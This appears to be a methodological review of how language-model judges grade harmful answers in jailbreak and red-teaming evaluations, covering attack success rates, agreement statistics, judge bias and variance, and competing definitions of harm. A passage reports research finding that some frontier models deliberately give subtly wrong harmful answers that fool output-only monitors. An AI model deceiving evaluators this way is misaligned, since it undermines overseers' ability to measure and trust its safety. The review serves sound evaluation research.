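# Language-model judges in AI safety evaluation: their bias, their variance, and the alternatives

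## What does a judge do in a safety evaluation?

A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, that researchers prompt to decide, in place of a human reader, whether another model's answer is harmful. Companies train their language models to refuse dangerous requests. They and outside researchers then test those refusals by trying to get harmful answers out of the model, a practice called red teaming. One round can produce thousands of answers, and the judge checks each one so that researchers can count the harmful ones. That count becomes the main result of the test, so the judge's mistakes affect the result.

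### From a request to a rate

A run starts with a list of harmful requests, such as AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 from 2023. The tester sends each request to the target model (the model whose safety is in question), either unchanged or reworded to get past the model's training. A grader then receives the model's answer, usually along with the request, and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The grader can be a person, a list of phrases, a trained classifier or a prompted judge.

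Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours around these steps, and they summarise the outcome in the way most of the field does. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the average verdict:

ASR = (1/N) × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N)

Here N is the number of answers and vᵢ is the grader's verdict on answer i.

When the grader is a judge, the tester pastes the answer into a prompt, normally with the request and written instructions (the rubric), and asks for a verdict. The rubric may define what makes an answer harmful (the criterion) or leave that to the judge model. Some prompts ask for a yes or no. Others ask for a score, and then the tester has to pick a cutoff, which can change the result substantially. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had a judge score answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate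 (ASR) was 4.6% when they counted every score of 3 or more as a success and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5.

N also needs care. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to state whether their percentage counts single answers or requests with at least one success among several tries. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts single answers. It made 15,652 attempts on each of three models, and a panel of five judges ruled between 2.7% and 8.2% of them harmful, depending on the model. Counting requests with at least one success gives much higher numbers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack got 392 tries per request and the other got one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%. But a request that succeeds only 1% of the time on a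 single try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, so the comparison shows very little about which attack is better.

Even with N settled, the formula uses the grader's verdicts, whether or not the answers are actually harmful. An ASR therefore depends on the grader as well as the target model. Wan and colleagues ran eight graders on the same answers from two of Meta's older chat models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, under one attack. The first author also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found 4.2% of the Llama 2 answers and 5.0% of the Llama 3 answers harmful. The eight graders' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

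### Phrase lists, classifiers and judges

There are three kinds of automated grader. The simplest is the rule-based grader, which usually checks an answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". It counts any answer that contains none of them as a success for the attacker. This check takes almost no compute, but it ignores what the answer means. In one case from Wan and colleagues, the target model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce. A phrase list can't distinguish that answer from real instructions.

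A safety classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into harmful and harmless. Classifiers can pick up on meaning, but Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, note that they often need training data for the particular kind of harm and struggle with kinds they weren't trained on. A judge needs no training of its own, and the tester can write its instructions in plain language and change them quickly. Purpura and colleagues attribute judges' popularity to this low barrier to entry and their impressive performance, but note that judges are slow.

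Phrase lists, classifiers and judges rank roughly in that order of sophistication, but the periods in which they were used overlap. In the earlier work that Mazeika and colleagues catalogue, one team used a trained classifier for offensive text in 2022, and in 2023 different teams used phrase lists, a trained classifier, GPT-4 as a judge, and reading by hand. These methods still coexist. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 51% used a classifier, 46% a judge, 18% a phrase list and 17% human annotation, often in combination.

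What pushed researchers towards judges was mostly volume. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes human reading as prohibitively expensive at the scale of current red teaming, where one attack method can try a single request up to 10,000 times. The other reason is that the answers are open-ended. If an attack fools an image classifier into labelling a cat as a dog, a program can check the label against the right one, but there is no answer key for a three-paragraph reply to a request for propaganda. Judges also did visibly better than phrase lists in early checks. In the one that Mazeika and colleagues ran, a GPT-4 judge matched the human verdict on 88% of answers and a phrase list on 70%. (Their own trained classifier reached 93%, so the prompted judge was not the best grader even then.)

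### Checking a grader against people

To test a grader, researchers have people label some of the same answers and compare the two sets of verdicts in a two-by-two table. The table below uses the error counts that Wan and colleagues report for their best judge, a GPT-4o prompt with a stated criterion and a yes-or-no output.

| | Human label: harmful | Human label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
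| **Judge: harmful** | 39 | 8 | 47 |
| **Judge: harmless** | 9 | 984 | 993 |
| **Total** | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

The 8 are false positives, harmless answers that the judge counted as harmful. The 9 are false negatives, harmful answers that it let through. Three measures follow directly:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches: 39/48, or 81%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes as harmless: 984/992, or 99.2%.
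- Precision is the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right: 39/47, or 83%.

Sensitivity and specificity each use only one column of the table, so they do not change merely because harmful answers become rarer or more common. Precision does change, because it uses both columns. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports that, before any attack, the rate of unsafe answers ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. If the judge in the table kept its sensitivity and specificity on both topics, its precision would be 96% for sexual content but 61% for violent crimes, where about two in five of its alarms would be false.

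Many papers report a simpler figure, raw agreement, which is the share of answers on which the grader and the human give the same verdict. For this judge it is (39 + 984)/1,040, or 98.4%. A grader that labeled every answer "harmless" without reading it would still score 95.4% on the same answers, with a sensitivity of zero.

Wan and colleagues also tested a classifier trained to detect toxic language, and it behaved almost like a grader that flags nothing. It flagged only 3 of the 1,040 answers and missed all 48 harmful ones, since harmful instructions are usually polite. Its raw agreement was still 95.1%. OpenAI's moderation filter, one of the eight graders in the main comparison, caught 13 of the 48 but also flagged 45 harmless answers. Its agreement was 92.3%, lower than that of a grader that flags nothing.

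Unbalanced sets like this one are common. In the corpus used in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 1,535 of 41,944 request-and-answer pairs were harmful, under 4%. The 88% that Mazeika and colleagues measured for GPT-4 is more impressive than it looks beside these figures. They chose their 600 test answers so that about half were harmful, so a grader that gave every answer the same label would have scored around 50%.

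Cohen's kappa is the standard repair. It measures how far agreement goes beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two raters judged independently while each kept their own overall rate of "harmful" verdicts. In the table, the judge returns "harmful" for 4.5% of answers and the human for 4.6%. Two independent raters with those rates would both choose "harmful" 0.2% of the time and "harmless" 91.1% of the time, so p_e is 0.9128. That gives κ = (0.9837 − 0.9128)/(1 − 0.9128), or 0.81. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The do-nothing grader gets exactly 0, the toxicity classifier slightly below 0, and the moderation filter 0.21.

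Kappa is also hard to interpret when one category is rare. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. When nearly all the shared ratings were "yes", kappa was 0.18. When the shared ratings were split evenly between "yes" and "no", with agreement still at 88%, kappa was 0.77. Kappas from two sets of answers are therefore hard to compare if harm is more common in one set than in the other. Sensitivity and specificity, reported separately, are more useful for most purposes in safety evaluation, and the raw counts are better still because every other measure can be calculated from them.

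The human labels used to check a judge also vary between annotators. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two annotators gave the same label to 92.57% of the pairs they both read, but their kappa was only 0.664. The first marked 161 pairs as harmful and the second marked 103. The study's judge marked 163 and agreed with the first annotator more closely (κ = 0.825) than the second annotator did. Human labels are therefore a reference point, and a judge's "error" is always a departure from a particular person's reading of a particular criterion.

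### Bias and variance

In the table, the judge flagged 47 answers and the human flagged 48, so the judge's overall ASR of 4.5% is almost exactly right. The judge missed nearly a fifth of the harmful answers, but its false alarms happened to offset those misses. This can also make a much worse grader look accurate. The moderation filter caught only 13 of the 48 harmful answers, while the phrase list caught 41, yet the filter's overall rate of 5.6% was closer to the human 4.6% than the phrase list's 6.5%. How far the errors offset each other can also change with the target model. The filter's rate was 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, although the human labels put the two models less than one point apart.

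Chouldechova and colleagues give the general rule. Write α for the true share of harmful answers under the chosen criterion. On average, the measured rate will be

E[ASR] = sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α)

The first term is the harmful answers that the judge catches, and the second is the harmless ones it wrongly counts as harmful. In their example, two target models both give harmful answers exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On one model, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84, which gives an expected ASR of 0.46. On the other, the rates are 0.90 and 0.70, which gives 0.60. The models are equally safe, but the second has a higher expected ASR because the judge leans more towards "harmful" when grading its answers.

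That lean is bias: error that keeps its direction and does not shrink when someone repeats the grading. Variance is the spread in the measured rate when someone repeats the grading under conditions that should make no difference, such as a second run of the same judge on the same answers. The two add up to the total error in a simple way:

E[(ASR − α)²] = (E[ASR] − α)² + Var(ASR)

In words, expected squared error equals bias squared plus variance.

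The second model's bias is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. If the measured rate also varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected squared error of a single run is 0.0100 + 0.0025 = 0.0125. Grading everything 25 times and averaging the results divides the variance by 25, provided the variations are independent, so the expected squared error becomes 0.0100 + 0.0001 = 0.0101. The typical error, which is the square root, falls from 0.112 to 0.100, or by about one percentage point. Further repetition can't reduce it below the bias of 0.10.

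A confidence interval does not reveal a judge's bias either. The usual interval around an ASR reflects the uncertainty from which answers were sampled, and it narrows as N grows, whether or not it is converging on the correct value. A judge can also be consistent and still be wrong. Wan and colleagues ran theirs at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so a second run would probably have missed most of the same nine harmful answers. Repeated runs can reveal variance without human involvement, but to detect bias, someone has to read and label a share of the answers.

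## What counts as a harmful answer?

Labeling answers as harmful requires a definition of "harmful", and red-teaming researchers haven't agreed on one. When a model judge and a person disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may be applying different criteria. A better judge would make fewer mistakes, but any difference in criteria would remain.

### Three criteria

The loosest criterion in common use counts any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. A stricter one requires that the target model did what the request asked, which Wan and colleagues call instruction compliance. The strictest requires that the answer could cause harm, which they call harmful consequence. The first two answers in the table come from their paper.

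| Request and answer | Did not refuse | Did what was asked | Could cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news: an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, with a note that it is false | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Bomb-making: a recipe for sauce | Yes | No | No |
| Dangerous technical instructions: detailed steps that would not work | Yes | On the surface | No |
| Dangerous technical instructions: steps that would work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

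In every row but the last, two careful graders could return opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

The measured success rate can depend heavily on the criterion. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used a set of 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. The set's creators had removed all explicit refusals, and human labellers counted 73 of the remaining answers as successful attacks. That is a success rate of 22%, whereas the first criterion, which counts any answer that isn't a refusal, would give 100%.

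Which of the three criteria is appropriate depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A developer who wants to know whether refusal training holds up may care about every answer that isn't a refusal, including the useless ones. Someone estimating how much a model would help a criminal needs the strictest criterion. Researchers also mix the criteria. In Wan and colleagues' labels, a request about weapons or hacking counts as a success if the model agrees and gives steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't fully work. For fake news or defamation, the answer must be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes don't count. The third row of the table would therefore be a success under their criterion and a failure under the strictest one.

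*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) avoids some of this trouble by having people sort answers into refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance and incoherence. The study counts both kinds of compliance as a sign of vulnerability, but a reader who prefers a stricter criterion can recalculate the results using only harmful compliance.

### Where the criterion comes from

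Most researchers take their criterion for harm from someone else. In June 2025 Wan and colleagues searched the main language-processing, human-computer interaction and AI venues for red-teaming papers, found 433, and kept the 76 that tested text-based language models. Sixty-six of the 76 report an attack success rate. Only 5 develop their own definition of harm, while 23 adopt one from earlier work, 18 leave the judgment to the grading model, and 23 give no definition. Some papers fall into more than one of these groups. The search required the words "red teaming", so it will have missed jailbreak studies that use other terms, and the counts are a less reliable guide to the field as a whole.

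A grading model left to decide what counts as harmful may have little information to go on. One judge prompt that Wan and colleagues took from the literature calls for a harmfulness rating of the answer from 1 to 5 and omits the user's request. The judge therefore can't check whether the target model did what the user asked.

The choice of requests also helps define what counts as harmful, and a poor list can spoil the result before any grading starts. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large published evaluation and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. They also read the ten requests in the "political activities" category, where that evaluation had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models. They judged that complying with one of the ten would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and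 two were clearly fine. Even if a judge correctly reported that the model complied with every request, the resulting rate would be a poor measure of safety.

### Eight graders on the same answers

Wan and colleagues ran eight graders on the same answers: a phrase list, three classifiers and four GPT-4o judge prompts, all taken from the papers they reviewed. The table gives each grader's ASR on the 520 answers from each model, its kappa against the human labels, and its errors on all 1,040 answers.

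| Grader | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Kappa | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Phrase list | 6.7% | 6.3% | .69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | .79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | .65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 3.5% | 7.7% | .21 | 35 | 45 |
| Judge, 1–5 scale, no stated criterion | 4.6% | 4.6% | .65 | 16 | 16 |
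| Judge, yes or no, no stated criterion | 4.4% | 5.2% | .76 | 10 | 12 |
| Judge, 0–10 scale, stated criterion | 6.3% | 6.2% | .71 | 7 | 24 |
| Judge, yes or no, stated criterion | 4.4% | 4.6% | .81 | 9 | 8 |

The graders agree on most answers but disagree on most of the harmful ones. All eight called 918 answers harmless and 10 harmful. They split on the other 112, which include 39 of the 48 answers that the human labelled harmful. Counting only the answers that all eight called harmful would give an ASR of 1.0%, while counting every answer that at least one grader flagged would give 11.7%.

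Two of the graders also give opposite results on which model is weaker. The HarmBench classifier makes Llama 2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, and the moderation filter does the opposite, while the human labels show no meaningful difference (p = .66). After correction for multiple comparisons, the moderation filter's gap remains statistically significant and the HarmBench classifier's does not. Still, a researcher who ran only one of these graders could have published either conclusion, depending on which one they chose.

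The individual errors show what went wrong, which a kappa of .21 does not. Of the moderation filter's 35 misses, 23 were answers to misinformation requests, which the filter has no category for. Those 23 reflect a difference in criterion, and arguably the fault lies with whoever chose the filter for this job. On Llama 3, the filter flagged 34 answers that the human considered harmless, and 32 of them contained refusal phrases. The filter is given only the answer, so a refusal that mentions bombs can trigger it. These false positives are plain errors, because no sensible criterion of harm covers a refusal to help build a bomb.

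The HarmBench classifier's results are harder to interpret. It missed 16 of the 26 harmful Llama 3 answers, and 14 of the 16 were responses to misinformation requests such as fake reviews. In a related case, Llama 3 answered a fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. The classifier and the best judge treated the story as parody, while Llama Guard and the moderation filter flagged it for violence. It's hard to call either verdict an error without first deciding whether a silly story counts as harmful.

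Agreement was higher when the judge's prompt stated a criterion, at .81 versus .76 for the yes-or-no prompts and .71 versus .65 for the scales. The prompts also differed in other ways, so Wan and colleagues treat this result as indicative only. The cutoff had a larger effect. On the 1–5 scale, counting only scores of 5 as harmful, instead of scores of 3 or more, lowered both the attack success rate (ASR) and kappa, which fell from .65 to .31. On the 0–10 scale, however, the ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff, because that judge's scores clustered at the two ends.

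All these kappas depend on one person's labels. The first author wrote the criterion after a pilot round of 520 other answers, didn't change it afterwards, and didn't see the graders' verdicts while labelling. The procedure was careful, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that another annotator could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere.

### Answers that comply but are useless

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to build a stricter criterion into a judge. The researchers had tried to reproduce a published attack with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They called such cases empty jailbreaks, in which the model doesn't refuse but gives the attacker nothing of value.

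Their rubric, StrongREJECT, gives the judge the request and the answer and tells it to reason about how well the answer addresses the request. The judge then returns three ratings. One records whether the model refused (r = 1) or not (r = 0). The other two, from 1 to 5, record how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averaging them, the score is

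score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal always scores 0, and so does a non-refusal with the lowest rating on both scales, since (1 + 1 − 2)/8 = 0. A fairly specific but unconvincing answer with s = 4 and c = 2 scores 0.5. The rescaling is easy to overlook, but without it, averaging the raw ratings would give the worst possible non-refusal a score of 1, and a cutoff of 0.5 would turn the rubric back into a check for refusals.

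Souly and colleagues compared the StrongREJECT judge with older graders on 1,361 answers, using the median rating from five paid labellers, rescaled to 0–1, as the reference. On average, the phrase list overstated harmfulness by 0.484, a GPT-4 judge that rated harmfulness on a plain scale overstated it by 0.208, and the StrongREJECT judge overstated it by 0.012. Souly and colleagues also ranked the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo by the average score each grader gave them. The StrongREJECT judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.846 with the labellers' ranking. The phrase list's ranking had a correlation of −0.394, so it tended to put the less useful attacks first.

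A negative correlation is odd, because even a crude grader should be of some use. Souly and colleagues explain it with two experiments on 37 attacks. They first used the attacks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests anyway. They then applied the attacks to harmless multiple-choice exam questions and gave these to GPT-4o. Refusal plays no part in either experiment, so any drop in quality comes from the attack itself. The attacks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin and the most wrong answers from GPT-4o. The exam result is more persuasive because the exam has an answer key, so scoring it doesn't depend on the team's own judge.

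Souly and colleagues set out to measure usefulness to an attacker and compared every grader with human ratings of that, so graders built for another criterion were bound to do worse. Mu's later comparison is a more independent check. It used the same underlying judge model for five grading procedures, so differences between those five come from the procedure. StrongREJECT matched the human labels on 93.0% of the 330 non-refusals described above, compared with 85.5% for a prompt that asks for a single overall verdict and 95.2% for JADES, which splits the request into sub-questions and scores each one.

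### Answers that sound right and are wrong

StrongREJECT rates whether an answer is specific and convincing, not whether it is correct. Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a chatbot, asked how to write hate mail, recommends invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. StrongREJECT and three other graders rated the answer harmful, but a human did not. A more careful judge should catch this error, because the answer is obvious nonsense.

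Fake harmful answers are much harder to detect when they are convincing. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle, deliberate mistakes. These answers fooled every monitor they tested that grades only the output text. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The frequency of this behavior varied unpredictably, even between models from the same family, and the team found no clear cause.

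Counting a faked answer as harmful is a false positive under the strictest criterion, and this error affects some models more than others. If one model fakes its answers and another refuses outright, neither helps the attacker, but the judge will give the first a much higher attack success rate (ASR). The problem would get worse as models improve.

Reading more carefully doesn't help a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge. Telling a subtly wrong chemical procedure from a right one requires knowing the chemistry or trying the procedure. Human annotators have the same limitation. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept a fabricated claim about an unfamiliar country because it sounds plausible.

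One way around this is to use requests whose answers can be checked. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) rewords ordinary maths problems around dangerous or unethical subjects, so that a safety-trained model may refuse them but the correct answers are still known. This makes correctness measurable, but the problems aren't really dangerous. Panfilov and colleagues instead trained simple classifiers on the target model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, and report that the classifiers reliably detect the deliberate fakes. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have.

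### Can rates built on different criteria be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates (ASRs) can't be compared across studies that define success differently. In their account, an ASR estimates a true rate that is undefined until someone fixes a success criterion, and the judge only approximates that criterion. If one study counts non-refusals and another counts usable instructions, their ASRs estimate different quantities, and neither a larger sample nor a more accurate judge will make them comparable. This is like a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A precise criterion can also be a poor measure of harm. For example, a researcher could define an undesirable answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly.

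The logic of the definitions seems right to me, but it doesn't show how often the choice of criterion changes a practical conclusion.

 The published results allow a rough test.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* applied eight attacks to three small models and graded the results with a phrase list, a trained classifier, and a judge using the StrongREJECT rubric. For an attack based on translation, the phrase list counted 144 successes out of 150, which ranked it first of the eight, while the judge counted 4, which ranked it last. Answers that only translated the request back into English explain much of the gap. They made up 31 of the 50 answers checked.

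That could be an outlier, but the phrase list and the judge also disagree across the whole ranking. For all eight attacks, their rank correlation is about −0.46, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Without the translation attack, it is still about −0.18. This is close to what Souly and colleagues found when they compared a phrase list with people. The warning from Chouldechova and colleagues therefore holds up well for ranking attacks.

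Graders agree more on how models rank than on the success rates themselves. Averaged over the eight attacks, the phrase list gives success rates of 87% for Vicuna, 74% for Qwen3 and 45% for Llama 2. The judge gives 47%, 23% and 10%, and the classifier 28%, 18% and 15%, so all three graders put the models in the same order. Similarly, when Wan and colleagues tried a second attack, which modifies the target model itself, all eight of their graders ranked it above the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

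So a large difference can persist under a different criterion, though its size changes, but a small one, like the gap between Llama 2 and Llama 3, may not. These results come from a few small models, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* neither repeated its full experiment nor checked its judge against independent labels, so some of the disagreement between its graders must be ordinary error. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting a comparison under more than one grader to see whether the conclusion holds.

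### How far people agree

Even with a written criterion, people disagree about which answers meet it, though they agree fairly well on ordinary jailbreak answers. Mu reports that three annotators who sorted 400 answers into failed, partly successful and successful reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823. (Alpha is similar to kappa but can handle more than two raters and ordered scales.) In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, two annotators sometimes disagreed even on whether an answer was a refusal, with a kappa of 0.757, and their kappa on all four classes was 0.727.

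Agreement falls on borderline cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for requests chosen because a strong safety classifier had misclassified them. Agreement can fall much further for some kinds of harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, annotators agreed best on physical harm and stereotyping, but kappa was 0.18 for erasure and 0.09 for pity, which is barely above chance. The annotators also tended to give their highest harm ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability, so their disagreement is probably not just noise.

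*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that people rated the harmfulness of GPT-4o's answers fairly consistently, but their ratings varied more for GPT-5 and several Claude models. A judge checked against human labels may therefore look worse on some models partly because people find those models' answers harder to classify.

Some human disagreement about harm is avoidable. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three people with three language models, all given the same detailed definition of harm. The models were unanimous more often in all three categories tested, though models can also agree because they share a bias. The study traced part of the human disagreement to systematic mistakes that better training would probably reduce. Researchers can also report disagreement instead of forcing a single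 verdict. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people, so a researcher can report what share of people found an answer unsafe.

Disagreement between human annotators limits how well any judge can score. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* reports that two annotators rated 15.3% and 9.8% of the same 1,050 answers as harmful. That 5.5-point gap is nearly as wide as the range across the eight graders that Wan and colleagues tested. The annotators disagreed with each other on 78 answers, and a yes-or-no judge has to contradict one of them on each. The paper's judge disagreed with the first annotator on 48 answers and with the second on 78, for a total of 126 disagreements. The 78 disputed answers account for one disagreement each, and the other 48 come from answers where the judge contradicted both annotators,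 at two per answer. The judge therefore contradicted both on 24 answers, less than a third of the number on which the annotators disagreed with each other.

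## In which directions do language-model judges err?

Some features of an answer that are unrelated to harm, such as an opening apology or a story wrapped around the instructions, sway a judge's verdict. Misses lower the ASR and false alarms raise it, and either effect is largest for target models whose answers have these features most often. Most of the errors that researchers have traced to these features are misses, although some graders err heavily toward false alarms. Much of the evidence comes from judges that are small or were released in 2023 and 2024.

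### Apologies and warmth

Refusals usually open with an apology, so an apology is a good clue that an answer is safe, but a model can also apologise and then comply. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested how heavily eleven judges from 2023 and 2024 rely on this clue. Each judge compared answers with otherwise identical copies that began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. The judge was asked which version was safer, and the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for the apologetic copy (the copy's share of wins minus its share of losses) was 97% in the detailed results, though the abstract gives the maximum as 98%. The figure was 83% for GPT-4o and 66% for Llama 3 70B.

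The 98% overstates the effect in a real comparison, because the two texts differed only in the apology. In a second test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared answers from two different models and added the apology to every answer from one of them. The apologetic model's win rate rose by 15 percentage points under GPT-4 Turbo and 13 under GPT-4o, but it rose by only 1 under Command R Plus and Mistral Large and fell by 8 under Command R.

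In both tests, the judge picks the safer of two answers, but an attack success rate (ASR) is calculated from verdicts on individual answers, so the tests don't show how much an apology would change an ASR. It would probably lower it, because most of these judges would be more likely to rate a harmful answer as safe if it started with "sorry". Matching answers against a list of refusal phrases produces the same error, because it counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase such as "sorry".

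Checking a judge against human labels can miss this problem. If nearly all the safe answers in the labelled set contain an apology, a judge that checks only for apologies will still agree with people very often. In this experiment, larger models generally agreed with people more than smaller ones did, but they weren't reliably less sensitive to apologies.

Other additions had smaller effects. An invented source made answers look less safe to most of the judges, by up to 8 points, which would raise an attack success rate. A closing offer of further help changed win rates by at most 2 points. The order of the two answers changed win rates by up to 29 points, but order can't affect an attack success rate calculated from a separate verdict on each answer.

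Warmth can mislead judges too. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companion and coaching conversations. The rubric capped the empathy score at 3 out of 5 for warmth without substance. Yet in the largest disagreements on empathy, the judges gave a 4 or 5 to warm but hollow messages that a psychologist gave a 1 or 2. Over the 173 messages in the comparison, Gemini's empathy scores averaged 0.59 points above the psychologist's, GPT's 0.28 above, and Claude's 0.25 below.

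Keeman and Keeman blame training that rewards models for pleasing users. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They compared the judges with a single psychologist, who helped design the rubric, and they have released their own rival judge.

### Stories, news reports and lists

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of answers while keeping their content the same. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 answers, half of them harmful, as a list, a news report and a story. A human annotator labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched the originals on at least 99% of the answers in each style. Four trained safety classifiers then judged every version, so the results may not carry over to prompted judges.

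The HarmBench classifier changed the most. Its false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36 when the answers became stories, which means 12 more misses in 50 harmful answers. The table below converts the reported error rates into the ASR that each classifier would produce. The correct ASR is about 50% in every column.

| Classifier | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 55% | 51% | 48% | 39% |
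| ShieldGemma | 30% | 31% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| WildGuard | 55% | 54% | 54% | 47% |

Stories lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 16 points under three of the four classifiers. Under Llama Guard 3, they raised it by 4 points, mostly because of extra false alarms. Lists made little difference under any classifier. A tester using the HarmBench classifier could therefore conclude that a model that tends to answer with stories is much safer than one that gives the same information plainly.

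### Harmful answers that small judges call evasive

Some prompted judges also miss harm when it appears in a story. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) studied this with four sets of 900 answers. The first two sets contain answers from Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B to 100 harmful requests, each tried with nine published attacks. The third set uses 100 new requests with the Qwen model, and the fourth uses the original requests with Microsoft's Phi-4 mini.

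Eight judges from five organisations sorted the answers in the first two sets into four classes: refusal, evasive, compliant and gibberish. (Six of them, plus two replacements, also graded the other two sets.) An evasive answer doesn't refuse but leaves out the harmful details, for instance by drifting into fiction or a general overview. The share of compliant answers is the ASR. Every judge received the same prompt and answers, so any difference between their counts comes from the judges. Bin Safi used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a majority vote over three runs, as the reference judge, but doesn't treat its verdicts as the truth.

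These are the counts for the Gemma 3 answers:

| Judge | Refusal | Evasive | Compliant | Gibberish | Agreement with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 78.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 | 73.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 610 | 239 | 51 | 0 | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 637 | 196 | 67 | 0 | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 | 0 | 87.7% |
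| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 1 | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 | 84.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B labelled no answers compliant, so its ASR was zero, compared with 14.2% for the reference judge and 19.9% for Claude Opus 5. Of the 128 answers that the reference labelled compliant, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 96 evasive and 32 refusals. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B also missed compliant answers, but not all of them. On the Qwen2.5 answers, the eight ASRs ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The pattern recurred in the third and fourth sets. Of the 280 answers in the first two sets that the reference labelled compliant, a fourth small model, Mistral 7B, labelled only 2 compliant.

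Llama 3.1 8B still agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the answers, but a judge that always returned "refusal" would score 71.6%. A judge that never used the compliant class but otherwise matched the reference could reach 85.8%, which is higher than Claude Opus 5's score. Agreement also doesn't show the direction of the differences. Qwen3 8B and Claude Opus 5 agree with the reference about equally often, but their ASR estimates are 5.7% and 19.9%.

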